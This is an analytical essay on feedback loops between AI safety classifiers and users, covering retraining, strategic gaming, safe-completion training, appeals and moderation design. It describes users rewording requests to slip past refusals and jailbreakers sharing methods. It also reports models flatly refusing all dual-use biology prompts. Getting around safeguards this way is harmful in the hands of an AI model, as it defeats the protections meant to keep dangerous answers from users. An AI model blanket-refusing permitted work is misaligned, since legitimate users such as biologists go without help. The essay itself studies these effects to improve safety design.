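Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable model need not be optimal. In a version with invented numbers, the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and the chance of heads rises by 2 points for every 10 points added to the forecast. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% overstates the chance of heads, which is then about 77%, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

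A chatbot company could in theory reduce its classifier's error by making users who seem suspicious more predictably hostile. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. The optimal model, meaning the one with the lowest error, may therefore be terrible for users.

At a stable point, the data no longer contradict the model, although a better model may exist. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. An engineer can check for stability by retraining and seeing whether the model stays the same. Checking whether a better model exists is much harder, because the data another model would produce don't exist until the company deploys that model.

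### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model under three conditions:

1. The error function is strongly convex. Its graph is a bowl with a curvature of at least γ everywhere, so it has one clear lowest point and no flat valley.
2. The error function is smooth. A change in the data changes the slope of the bowl by at most L times as much.
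3. People don't react too strongly. If two models differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε units, and ε is smaller than γ/L.

If two companies have identical users and their classifiers are 8 units apart, their data are at most 8ε apart. Each company retrains by finding the bottom of its own bowl-shaped loss. Smoothness limits how much the difference in data can tilt one bowl relative to the other, and curvature limits how far that tilt can move the bottom. The new classifiers are therefore at most 8 × εL/γ apart. If εL/γ is 0.5, the gap is at most 4 after one round of retraining, then 2, then 1, so both companies approach the same model.

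The closer that ratio is to 1, the longer this takes. Reducing the gap to less than a tenth of its original size takes four rounds at a ratio of 0.5 and 22 at 0.9. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) links the same ratio to whether a repeatedly retrained model can give valid uncertainty ranges for its predictions.

If any one of the three conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, every outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than one half, and 0 otherwise. The retrained models' predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

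A safety service is somewhat like this, because a user whose score rises from 79 to 80 may go from getting an answer to getting a refusal. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that such thresholds can break the third condition. Large neural networks don't satisfy the first condition, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that relaxes it by measuring how people react to a model's predictions instead of its parameters.

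Retraining can settle even when the theorem doesn't guarantee it, so a company can't conclude from the lack of a guarantee that retraining will fail. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using the records of 18,357 people, who could adjust three of their ten features to look more creditworthy. Retraining settled within a few rounds when people reacted weakly and failed to settle when they reacted strongly. Only the weakest reaction in the simulation met the theorem's conditions, but retraining also settled under some stronger ones.

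### A signal beneath the feedback

The theorem is most useful when a model has little influence on people. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studied what happens when its influence is strong. He assumed that the outcome has one part that depends on the model and one that doesn't:

expected outcome = α × stable signal + β × deployed prediction

On a video platform, for example, the stable signal might be a video's quality, and the outcome might be how long people watch it. The number α is the strength of the signal. The feedback coefficient, β, is how much the observed outcome changes when the deployed prediction increases by one unit. Predictions are partly self-fulfilling if β is positive and partly self-negating if it is negative.

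Hardt also allowed for regularisation, which penalises large predictions during training. Engineers usually use it to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it dampens the feedback. With a penalty of δ, each round of retraining gives

next prediction = (α × stable signal + β × current prediction) ÷ (1 + δ)

and the predictions stop changing at

α × stable signal ÷ (1 + δ − β).

Retraining reaches this point from any start if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ.

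In an invented example, 2% of a service's users would attempt misuse if there were no classifier. α is 1, and the first model predicts 0.

| β | Penalty δ | Successive estimates | Final estimate | Observed rate at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2%, 3%, 3.5%, 3.75% | 4% | 4% |
| −0.5 | 0 | 2%, 1%, 1.5%, 1.25% | 1.33% | 1.33% |
| −1.2 | 0 | 2%, 0, 2%, 0 | None | None |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33%, 1.78%, 1.93%, 1.98% | 2% | 3% |

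In the first row, the company predicts a rate of 4% and observes 4%, so it has no reason to suspect that the classifier doubled the rate.

β describes what the company records, so it can be positive even if users have not become any worse. For example, it would be positive if staff watched high-scoring users more closely, or if the company recorded every blocked request as an attack. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes a similar problem in fraud detection, where the system itself determines the recorded outcome of some cases.

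In the second row, the classifier prevents some misuse. If the company decided from its accurate estimate of 1.33% that misuse was rare enough to ignore, and switched the classifier off, the rate would return to 2%. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that many systems exist to make their own predictions false. It proposes estimating how each retraining affects outcomes, as well as the effect of deploying the system at all. In this row, retraining once on more recent data lowers the estimate from 2% to 1%, and misuse rises from 1% to 1.5% as a result.

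The third row shows a service that overreacts. A prediction of 2% leads to so many interventions that misuse disappears. (The formula gives −0.4%, treated here as 0.) The next model predicts 0, the interventions stop, and 2% of users attempt misuse again.

In the last row, the penalty brings the estimate back to the underlying 2%, but only because δ happens to equal β. The company would still record misuse by 3% of users, so an engineer who compared the predictions with the data would think the model too lenient and might remove the penalty.

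If β is 1 or more, retraining without a penalty raises the estimates until they hit 100%. Hardt showed that a large enough penalty always prevents this. For positive feedback, setting δ to twice β is enough. The final estimates may be far too low, but all by the same proportion, so they still rank people correctly. In his example, clicks depend 90% on how prominently a platform displays an item and 10% on its quality, and repeated retraining eventually ranks the items by quality.

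Settling could take a long time. With those proportions, Hardt's bound on the error shrinks by a tenth per round in a version of his method that keeps only the relative sizes of the predictions. At that rate, a company that retrained every three months might need more than five years to remove nine-tenths of the error.

The correct ranking also depends on everyone having the same β. Suppose 3% of crime novelists and 2% of teenagers would attempt misuse without a classifier. The novelists ignore its decisions, and the teenagers react with a β of 0.5. Without a penalty, the estimates settle at 3% for the novelists and 4% for the teenagers, which is the wrong order. Hardt's equations allow β to vary between people, but the ranking is then no longer guaranteed. A penalty of 1 would restore the right order here, but the company would have to know that it needed one.

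### Measuring the feedback

Hardt found a way to calculate β from three successive models, so the company doesn't have to wait for retraining to settle. Without a penalty, β is the second change in the estimate divided by the first. If the estimates are 2%, 3% and 3.5%, the changes are 1 and 0.5 points, so β is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 × 2% from the second estimate, 3%, gives the underlying rate of 2%. With a penalty, β is the ratio of the changes multiplied by 1 + δ.

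But this method works only if nothing else changes between models. If a news story raised the underlying rate from 2% to 2.3% just before the third model, the estimates would be 2%, 3% and 3.8%. The company would calculate a β of 0.8 and an underlying rate of 1.4%, and expect the estimates to settle at 7%, when they would actually settle at 4.6%. Hardt acknowledges that the method fails when conditions change over time, unless one knows more about how they change.

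Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, instead propose an experiment that assigns predictions at random and tests whether outcomes differ between the groups. This separates the effect of a prediction from the reasons for making it. If a flag raised misuse from 2% to 3%, their formula gives a minimum of about 1,900 people per group to detect the increase, or about 154,000 if the rise were only to 2.1%. Tests of these sizes would still miss the effect about half the time, and an 80% chance of finding it would take roughly twice as many people.

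A large chatbot service has enough users for this, but it would have to treat randomly chosen people as dangerous, or withhold crisis information from randomly chosen people who seem suicidal. Gower-Winter and Krempl recognise that collecting such samples may be unethical.

We know of no published estimate of β for an AI safety classifier, and even its sign is uncertain. Violations fell after Facebook deleted people's comments, which suggests a negative value, while the juvenile justice trials suggest a positive one. But none of this research measured how people respond to a change in a predicted score.

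### Gaming as a calculation

Hardt's equation covers changes in outcomes. The carer who poses as a pharmacology student has changed only his wording, which strategic classification models formally. Hardt and three co-authors introduced it in 2016 as a game in which the company moves first by deploying a classifier. Each person then changes their input to the classifier, but not their true category, if a better decision is worth more to them than the effort. Perdomo and colleagues showed that this is a special case of performative prediction, so their theorem applies to it too.

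Suppose a service blocks messages that score 50 or more out of 100. An answer is worth 10 units of effort to every user, and lowering the score by one point takes one unit. Everyone whose message scores from 50 to 59 will reword it, and someone whose message scores 65 will give up.

If the company anticipates this, it can block everything from 40 upwards. Users who originally scored 50 or more would have to lower their scores by more than 10 points, so they stop trying. The company again blocks exactly the messages it wanted to block, but users who score from 40 to 49 have to disguise their harmless questions to get an answer. Researchers call this extra effort social burden. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the classifiers that are optimal under the standard assumptions of strategic classification impose more social burden than those that are optimal under many other assumptions about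 people.

Those assumptions fit chatbot users badly. In the standard model, people know exactly how the classifier works and always make the best choice, but chatbot users have to guess what triggered a refusal. If even a small fraction of people don't act strategically, there may be no stable point. Rewording a question also takes very little effort. If lowering a score by one point took only a fifth of a unit of effort, people could lower their scores by up to 50 points, and the company in the example would have to block every message to stay ahead of them.

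The model must also distinguish gaming from improvement. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) reviews research on both and notes that accuracy falls as gaming spreads.

An even more basic difficulty is that there may be no correct answer to whether a user is malicious. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (2025) argues that accuracy isn't well defined for user posts because they have no true labels. If the same holds for "malicious", a company can calculate how often its classifier agrees with its reviewers, but it can't calculate the classifier's performative risk.

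### Missing outcomes and slow reactions

The convergence results also assume that the company learns everyone's true outcome, which it doesn't if it has only selective labels. Valdrighi and colleagues proved that retraining on these labels alone can end as far from the right model as the available settings allow, even if nobody reacts to the classifier.

The proof uses two groups, containing 90% and 10% of people. Everyone has the same outcome, but the model has only one adjustable number, which raises the small group's score and lowers the large group's by the same amount. The company sees outcomes only for the small group because only that group scores above the threshold. All of those outcomes are positive, so retraining pushes the small group's score to its maximum and the large group's to its minimum. With complete data, the model would have given both groups the same score.

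Valdrighi and colleagues propose making worst-case assumptions about the missing outcomes, within plausible limits. In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants each, their method stayed closer than the alternatives to a model with complete data. To set the limits, however, the lender has to know how much repayment rates can differ between similar applicants, which it can't learn from accepted applicants alone.

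*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that including data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge in a wider range of problems. In the lending simulation, however, this method performed almost the same as training on the latest accepted applicants, presumably because the old data had the same gaps as the new.

People's reactions can also build up. In the original theory, deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the data also depend on the previous state of the population. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome depends equally on the last outcome and on the current model. Retraining then converges only if the strength of that dependence is below 0.5, whereas the original theorem would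 allow any strength below 1.

In the example of 2% underlying misuse, with a β of 0.6 alone, the estimate would settle at 5%. If 0.6 of the previous round's misuse also carried over, perhaps because users held a grudge, the estimate would rise from 2% to 4.4% to 7.3% and keep growing.

Brown and colleagues also studied groups that react at different speeds. Someone who learns a jailbreak from an old forum post is reacting to a classifier that the company may already have replaced. One option is to wait until every group has caught up with a classifier before retraining it. The company then retrains less often, and convergence takes about as long.

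Trying a new classifier on a few users first may not prevent such surprises. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Performative Learning Theory* that in the worst case the people in the sample behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. They also found a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. The more a model changes people's behaviour, the less reliable its guarantees become for people outside the sample.

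### When the signal itself moves

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say that Hacking's looping effect occurs in machine learning but that performative prediction doesn't adequately capture it. They don't explain why. Hardt's later equation suggests a reason, but the analysis from here on is not his.

In the equation with constant α and β, feedback lasts only as long as the prediction does. If the company in the 2% example switched its classifier off, misuse would return to 2%, however high the estimates had been. But a user who had come to see himself differently wouldn't change back. His change would be in the part of the outcome that no longer depends on the current prediction, which is the signal that Hardt's basic model holds fixed.

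Even a small lasting change can alter the result. Suppose β is 0.5 and, after each round, a tenth of the misuse caused by the classifier becomes permanent. The estimates are then 2%, 3%, 3.6%, 4.05%, 4.46% and 4.86%, which pass the old limit of 4% and keep rising. If the company switched the classifier off at that point, misuse would fall to about 2.9% rather than return to 2%. Real growth would probably slow, since only some users are likely to change permanently, but the final rate would still be higher than the fixed-signal model predicts.

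Hardt lets the signal vary over time and proves that the choice of first model eventually stops mattering if feedback is weak enough relative to the penalty. But the proof compares two starting models under the same sequence of signals. If past classifiers have changed the signal, two services that began with similar users but different classifiers could end up with lastingly different users. Retraining would not erase the difference, because each classifier would be learning accurately from people whom earlier classifiers had helped to change.

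If policy staff also revise the definition of misuse, the old 2% and the new estimate measure different things. The estimates might settle afterwards, but finding out how far they are from the original underlying rate would require applying the old definition to the new data.

The signal behind "under age" can't move in this way, because it is tied to a date of birth. Repeated retraining is therefore more likely to find the truth about users' ages than about their malice, provided the company learns the real ages of some people it classified as adults.

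## Which designs weaken the loop, and at what cost?

A company can act on any of the three links in a looping effect. It can give users less of a label to react to, make a label less likely to change them, or stop their changed behaviour from misleading the next classifier. Researchers have tested several such measures for other purposes, such as making chatbots more helpful, but nobody appears to have tested whether any reduces looping on an AI service. Most also have a drawback, because the information that leads a company to mislabel harmless people often helps it catch dangerous ones.

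### Judging the answer instead of the person

The most direct way to avoid mislabelling the carer is to stop guessing what kind of person he is. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried this with GPT-5. Earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable, and then either answered in full or refused. One of them, o3, gave detailed instructions for igniting a firework material when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a request for the same information sounded slightly more suspicious.

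Safe-completion training judges the answer. While the model practises on safety-related prompts, each answer gets a helpfulness score and a safety score, both from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

Here is how three possible replies to the carer might score, with invented numbers:

- **A lethal dose of morphine:** 1 × 0 = 0
- **A bare refusal:** 0.1 × 1 = 0.1
- **The signs of an overdose, and how to reach a palliative nurse at night:** 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

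The third reply wins, and the model doesn't have to work out whether it is talking to a carer, an addict or a poisoner.

OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled comparison with a model that differed only in being trained to refuse, the safe-completion model gave safer answers to ambiguous requests. Its safe replies to malicious requests were more helpful, by over a point on a four-point scale. Human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%. The safe-completion model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

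GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The models differed in many other ways, so the training may not explain the whole gap.

None of these tests measured whether users felt accused. The method also doesn't entirely stop the model from judging the user. If someone clearly states a harmful intent, OpenAI's policy is to refuse even general information that the model would give anyone else.

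Later research found that vague answers can still be unsafe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on innocent, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks. When models answered the ambiguous requests in general terms, an automatic grader judged 58% of the answers unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. A general description can still reveal a useful method or weak point. When models instead gave detailed help with a safer version of the task, the grader judged only 19% of the answers unsafe. These percentages are rough because the grader was less reliable on ambiguous requests than individual human raters.

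The researchers also tried five wordings of each ambiguous request. In about a quarter of cases, a model's answers were safe for some wordings and unsafe for others. Users who notice this will learn that rewording a request can get them the answer they want, which is how the carer's false story got into the training data.

Not every company's models behave this way. In *RefusalBench* (2026), all three versions of Claude Opus flatly refused every prompt about biology that had both legitimate and harmful uses. That may be sensible where one bad answer could do enormous damage, but it also denies biologists help with legitimate work.

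OpenAI still trains for safe completion. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses safe completion as the main measure of safety on difficult prompts, and reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessors to add "unnecessarily judgmental caveats". But OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, so whether an answer is acceptable can again depend on a judgement about the user.

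### Asking for a reason, and wording a refusal

A chatbot that is unsure why the carer wants to know about morphine could ask him. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when a user explains a request, using conversations written around 398 requests that sounded harmful but had an innocent purpose. At first, the 14 models supplied between 11% and 38% of the harmless information that the simulated user needed. After the user explained, they had supplied between 37% and 75%. Arguing or rewording the request worked less well. GPT-5.4 went from 31% to 65% with an explanation, but only to 43% without one.

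Explanations also led to riskier replies. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 or more is harmful, GPT-5.4's worst reply averaged 1.4 at the start, 2.7 in conversations with an explanation and 2.1 in those without. Some of the increase reflects conversation length, since more replies give a model more chances to produce a bad one. Qwen3-Next-80B reached 3.9 with an explanation, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 2.1.

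The simulated users always told the truth and volunteered their reasons. A real poisoner could give the carer's explanation word for word. Asking a question is therefore useful for choosing among safe answers, but dangerous if the right reply unlocks an unsafe one. It could weaken the loop mainly by letting the carer mention his dying father before he learns to pose as a student, so that the next training set would contain his real reason.

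If the chatbot has to refuse, it can present the refusal as its own limit by saying, "I don't give lethal doses to anyone, because I can't check who is asking." *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the refusal but steers the model towards an explanation and constructive alternatives. If the advertising results carry over, a rule that applies to everyone should have little effect on users' self-image, but nobody appears to have tested this wording on chatbot users. The wording also has to be true, and "anyone" is false if verified doctors can get the answer or if the refusal came from a flag on the carer's account.

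### Should users know how the company has labelled them?

Keeping a label secret prevents a user from coming to identify with it, but also from correcting it. If the company discloses the label, he can appeal, but an attacker would learn to change his wording or open a new account. Secrecy is also unreliable, because someone who keeps getting vague answers may infer a label, and his guess could be worse than the truth.

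A reasonable compromise is to tell users that a restriction exists, what it is broadly for, when it ends and how to contest it, while keeping the exact threshold and detection signals secret. This would still frustrate honest users. For example, the developer who wanted to know which prompt had triggered his cyber abuse warning would probably get only part of an answer.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives social media users a right to contest decisions like these. Platforms must give reasons when they restrict someone's content or account, and must handle complaints. Users can also challenge a "shadow ban", which makes their posts less visible without removing them. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them.

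Users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body for free. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* counts nine certified bodies. In the first half of 2025, settlement bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

These percentages aren't error rates, because people presumably appeal the decisions they think are wrong. But the almost 50 million reversals are known mistakes, and a platform that trained its next classifier on its original decisions, without the corrections, would teach it to repeat those mistakes.

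Decisions about accounts are harder for outsiders to review than decisions about single posts, because a ban may rest on months of signals that only the platform holds. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists suspended accounts among the disputes it accepts, but *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech* (Page, 2026) reports the centre's complaint that platforms obstruct its attempts to review them. Platforms' own complaint systems have problems too. The accounting firm KPMG compared audits carried out under the Act and found that complaint handling was among the duties with the most negative opinions.

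Appeals also help some people more than others. A novelist who loses an account over a fictional murder plot will probably appeal. Someone who is wrongly shown a suicide warning may feel ashamed and leave instead, and a company that learned only from appeals would never find out about the mistake.

### Flags that expire and penalties that escalate

A permanent flag keeps affecting a user long after he has changed. A flag that fades gives him a reason to follow the rules and limits the damage if it was wrong. Suppose a flag adds 40 points to the score of each new message and loses half its weight every month. A message that would otherwise score 30 scores 70 at first, so a service with a threshold of 50 blocks it. Two months later the same message scores 40, and the user gets an answer.

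The Roblox experiments by Gleason and colleagues suggest that the deterrent effect of a penalty also fades. One experiment randomly assigned people with a first violation in a month to a suspension of an hour or a day. Of those suspended for an hour, 27% broke the rules again before the 26-day experiment ended. The day-long suspension reduced that share by 6.7%, or about 18 fewer reoffenders per 1,000 people. The reduction was 33% while only the day-long suspension was still in force, 5.7% two weeks after it began, and 3.1% after three weeks.

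If deterrence fades this quickly, a company needs another reason to keep a flag for a year, such as the flag's predictive value. Past violations do predict future ones. In the second experiment, which involved people on their second violation in a month, 47% of those given the shorter suspension reoffended. But they spent about two and a half times as many hours on Roblox as the people in the first experiment, so they had more opportunities to reoffend. Deleting old flags loses useful information, though probably less than the raw rates suggest.

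Many services begin with a warning and impose harsher penalties for repeat violations. This protects the carer from losing his account over one message, but it reserves the harsher penalties for persistent offenders, and on Roblox longer suspensions worked least well on that group. Suspending people for a day instead of an hour cut reoffending by 12.6% among those with no earlier violations and by 4.4% among those with five or more.

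People also got around the suspensions. While only the longer suspension was in force, reoffending fell by 33%, but it would have fallen by 100% if nobody could have evaded the suspension. Gleason and colleagues think that people switched to other accounts.

That is an argument for offering banned users a way back. If a user returns openly, the company can still see his history, which it loses if he secretly opens a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker allegedly did. But being allowed back doesn't reform people, and the restored Twitter accounts in *I'll be back* posted in much the same tone as before. A company could restore ordinary features first and riskier ones only after a person has reviewed the case. The reviewer should hear the user's explanation, which the classifier never had.

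### Protecting the next classifier

The least burdensome protection is good record-keeping. With each training example, a company can store which classifier and policy were in use, what reply the user saw and why the example was selected. The carer's claim to be a pharmacology student would carry a note that it came a minute after a refusal. Engineers could give it less weight, or show reviewers both messages together. But the note links two messages from the same person, so even this requires the company to keep some of his history for a while.

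OpenAI's system card for Astra shows why such notes matter. The company built its main set of difficult prompts around cases its existing models handled badly, and some of its jailbreak tests used attacks designed to beat earlier models. OpenAI explains this and warns that the results don't represent ordinary traffic. Someone who later found the same data without the explanation could easily overestimate how dangerous users were or how much the models had improved.

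A company should also avoid labelling every message from a banned account as abuse. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) looked at Twitter users whose sampled tweet was harmless. Scams made up 23.2% of the other tweets from users Twitter had suspended, compared with 0.2% for the rest. Twitter probably had good reason to suspend many of these users, but their sampled tweets would have been misleading examples of abuse.

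Random audits address the problem of selective labels. In the earlier example of a million users, the classifier missed 50 dangerous people and left about 989,000 accounts unflagged. If staff checked 10,000 of those at random, they would find 0.5 dangerous people on average, which is too few to learn from.

A better audit checks more of the accounts that scored just below the threshold. If 40 of the 50 were among the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged accounts, staff who checked a random 5,000 of these would find about ten. Each would count as four in the training data, because staff checked a quarter of the group. The company should still audit some low-scoring accounts, since otherwise it would never discover a kind of danger that its classifier can't recognise. The drawback is that staff read the private conversations of people who have done nothing to attract suspicion.

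An audit can't show what would have happened if the service had acted differently. To find that out, the company has to leave some flagged people alone, or at least vary how it treats them. The Roblox experiments are a useful model because they randomised the treatment of about 774,000 people without exempting anyone from punishment. The researchers excluded extremely serious violations and children under 13. Participants had agreed to experiments only through Roblox's terms of service, which some people will think is not enough.

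A chatbot company could compare a refusal with a clarifying question for low-risk requests, or a 30-day flag with a 90-day one. Repeating the comparison with each new classifier would show whether users' reactions were getting stronger. If the reactions were strong, the company could retrain the classifier less often or regularise it more.

Users may also tell each other how the service treated them, which would blur the difference between the groups. Gleason and colleagues checked whether a day's suspension deterred people less if their friends had received only an hour, and found no strong evidence that it did. Such sharing might be more of a problem among jailbreakers who compare notes on Discord.

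### Moderation as feedback control

*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* proposes choosing penalties roughly as a thermostat controls a heater. The moderator measures the state of the whole platform, compares it with a target, acts, and measures again. It can leave a post alone, warn the author, show the post to fewer people, remove it, or ban the author. It also tries to keep the penalty proportionate to the post.

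The researchers tested two such controllers. One, a predictive controller, estimates the consequences of each action 50 steps ahead. The other, called PID, responds to the current gap between the platform and its target, the gap accumulated so far and how fast the gap is changing. Both ran only in simulation, on 10,000 artificial users. The table, in which lower values are better, gives the average number of actions per run in calm conditions, and the total deviation from the targets for harmful content, activity and engagement.

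| Method | Actions, calm period | Deviation, calm period | Deviation, surge of harmful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 0 | 0.462 | 1.324 |
| Remove posts above a fixed threshold | 40,882 | 0.645 | 1.263 |
| Match the penalty to each post | 46,819 | 0.315 | 1.241 |
| Predictive controller | 71,566 | 0.080 | 0.908 |
| PID controller | 55,516 | 0.061 | 0.649 |

The controllers did best partly by choosing milder penalties, and the predictive one never banned anyone. But it also took 75% more actions than the fixed threshold. If warnings work as labels, a system that bans fewer people but warns many more could cause more looping.

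The scores depend heavily on what the designers valued. In calm conditions, removing posts above a fixed threshold scored worse than no moderation, because the scoring weighted lost activity and engagement as much as harm. During the surge, the PID controller became harsher towards more severe posts. A person could therefore get a heavier penalty for the same post because other people were behaving badly, which would be hard to defend in an appeal.

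The simulation also leaves out much of the loop. The moderator knows the average effect of every penalty in advance. For example, a warning makes later posts 10% less harmful on average, and the effect never wears off. Penalties can occasionally backfire, but users never learn to disguise posts, and no classifier is retrained on the results. The paper sketches a version that would learn the effects of penalties by trying them out, but does not test it.

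### When a company needs a record of the person

The strongest argument against forgetting users' past conversations is that some threats show up only across many requests. In OpenAI's hardest tests on self-harm and violence, typically "no single message reveals a user's potentially harmful intent". Suppose 1% of users ask about each of four steps in an attack. If those interests were unrelated, only one user in 100 million would ask about all four. A service could notice that person only if it looked at their history across conversations.

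The stakes are higher with models that can do more of the work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. It also says the company monitors accounts it considers higher risk across a wider context. OpenAI admits its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work that doesn't appear directly related to cybersecurity. A user's interests are also usually related, so a harmless user's questions can form a suspicious pattern, as the carer's did.

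So a company probably needs some person-level records, but it can limit what they affect. If a user shows a suspicious pattern of questions about breaking into networks, the company could restrict help with that subject and leave the user's other conversations unrestricted. It could also keep the pattern out of its training labels until a person has checked it.

Several measures that seem reasonable for rude messages or borderline questions are unsafe when the possible harm is severe.

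| Measure | Danger when the harm is severe | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in general terms | The answer may still reveal a method or weak point | Help with a safer task, or refuse |
| Ask for a reason | An attacker can invent one | Use the reason only to choose among safe answers |
| Explain a flag fully | A suspect may learn of it before anyone can intervene | Delay the explanation |
| Let a flag expire by date | A patient attacker can wait | Have a person review it first |
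| Restore a banned account automatically | Someone still planning violence regains access | Let a person decide, and restore access in stages |
| Withhold intervention at random | Someone in crisis gets no help, or an attacker gets an answer | Compare two responses that are both safe |

Auditing at random and recording which classifier was in use are not comparably dangerous, because neither gives anyone an answer or an account they would otherwise be denied.
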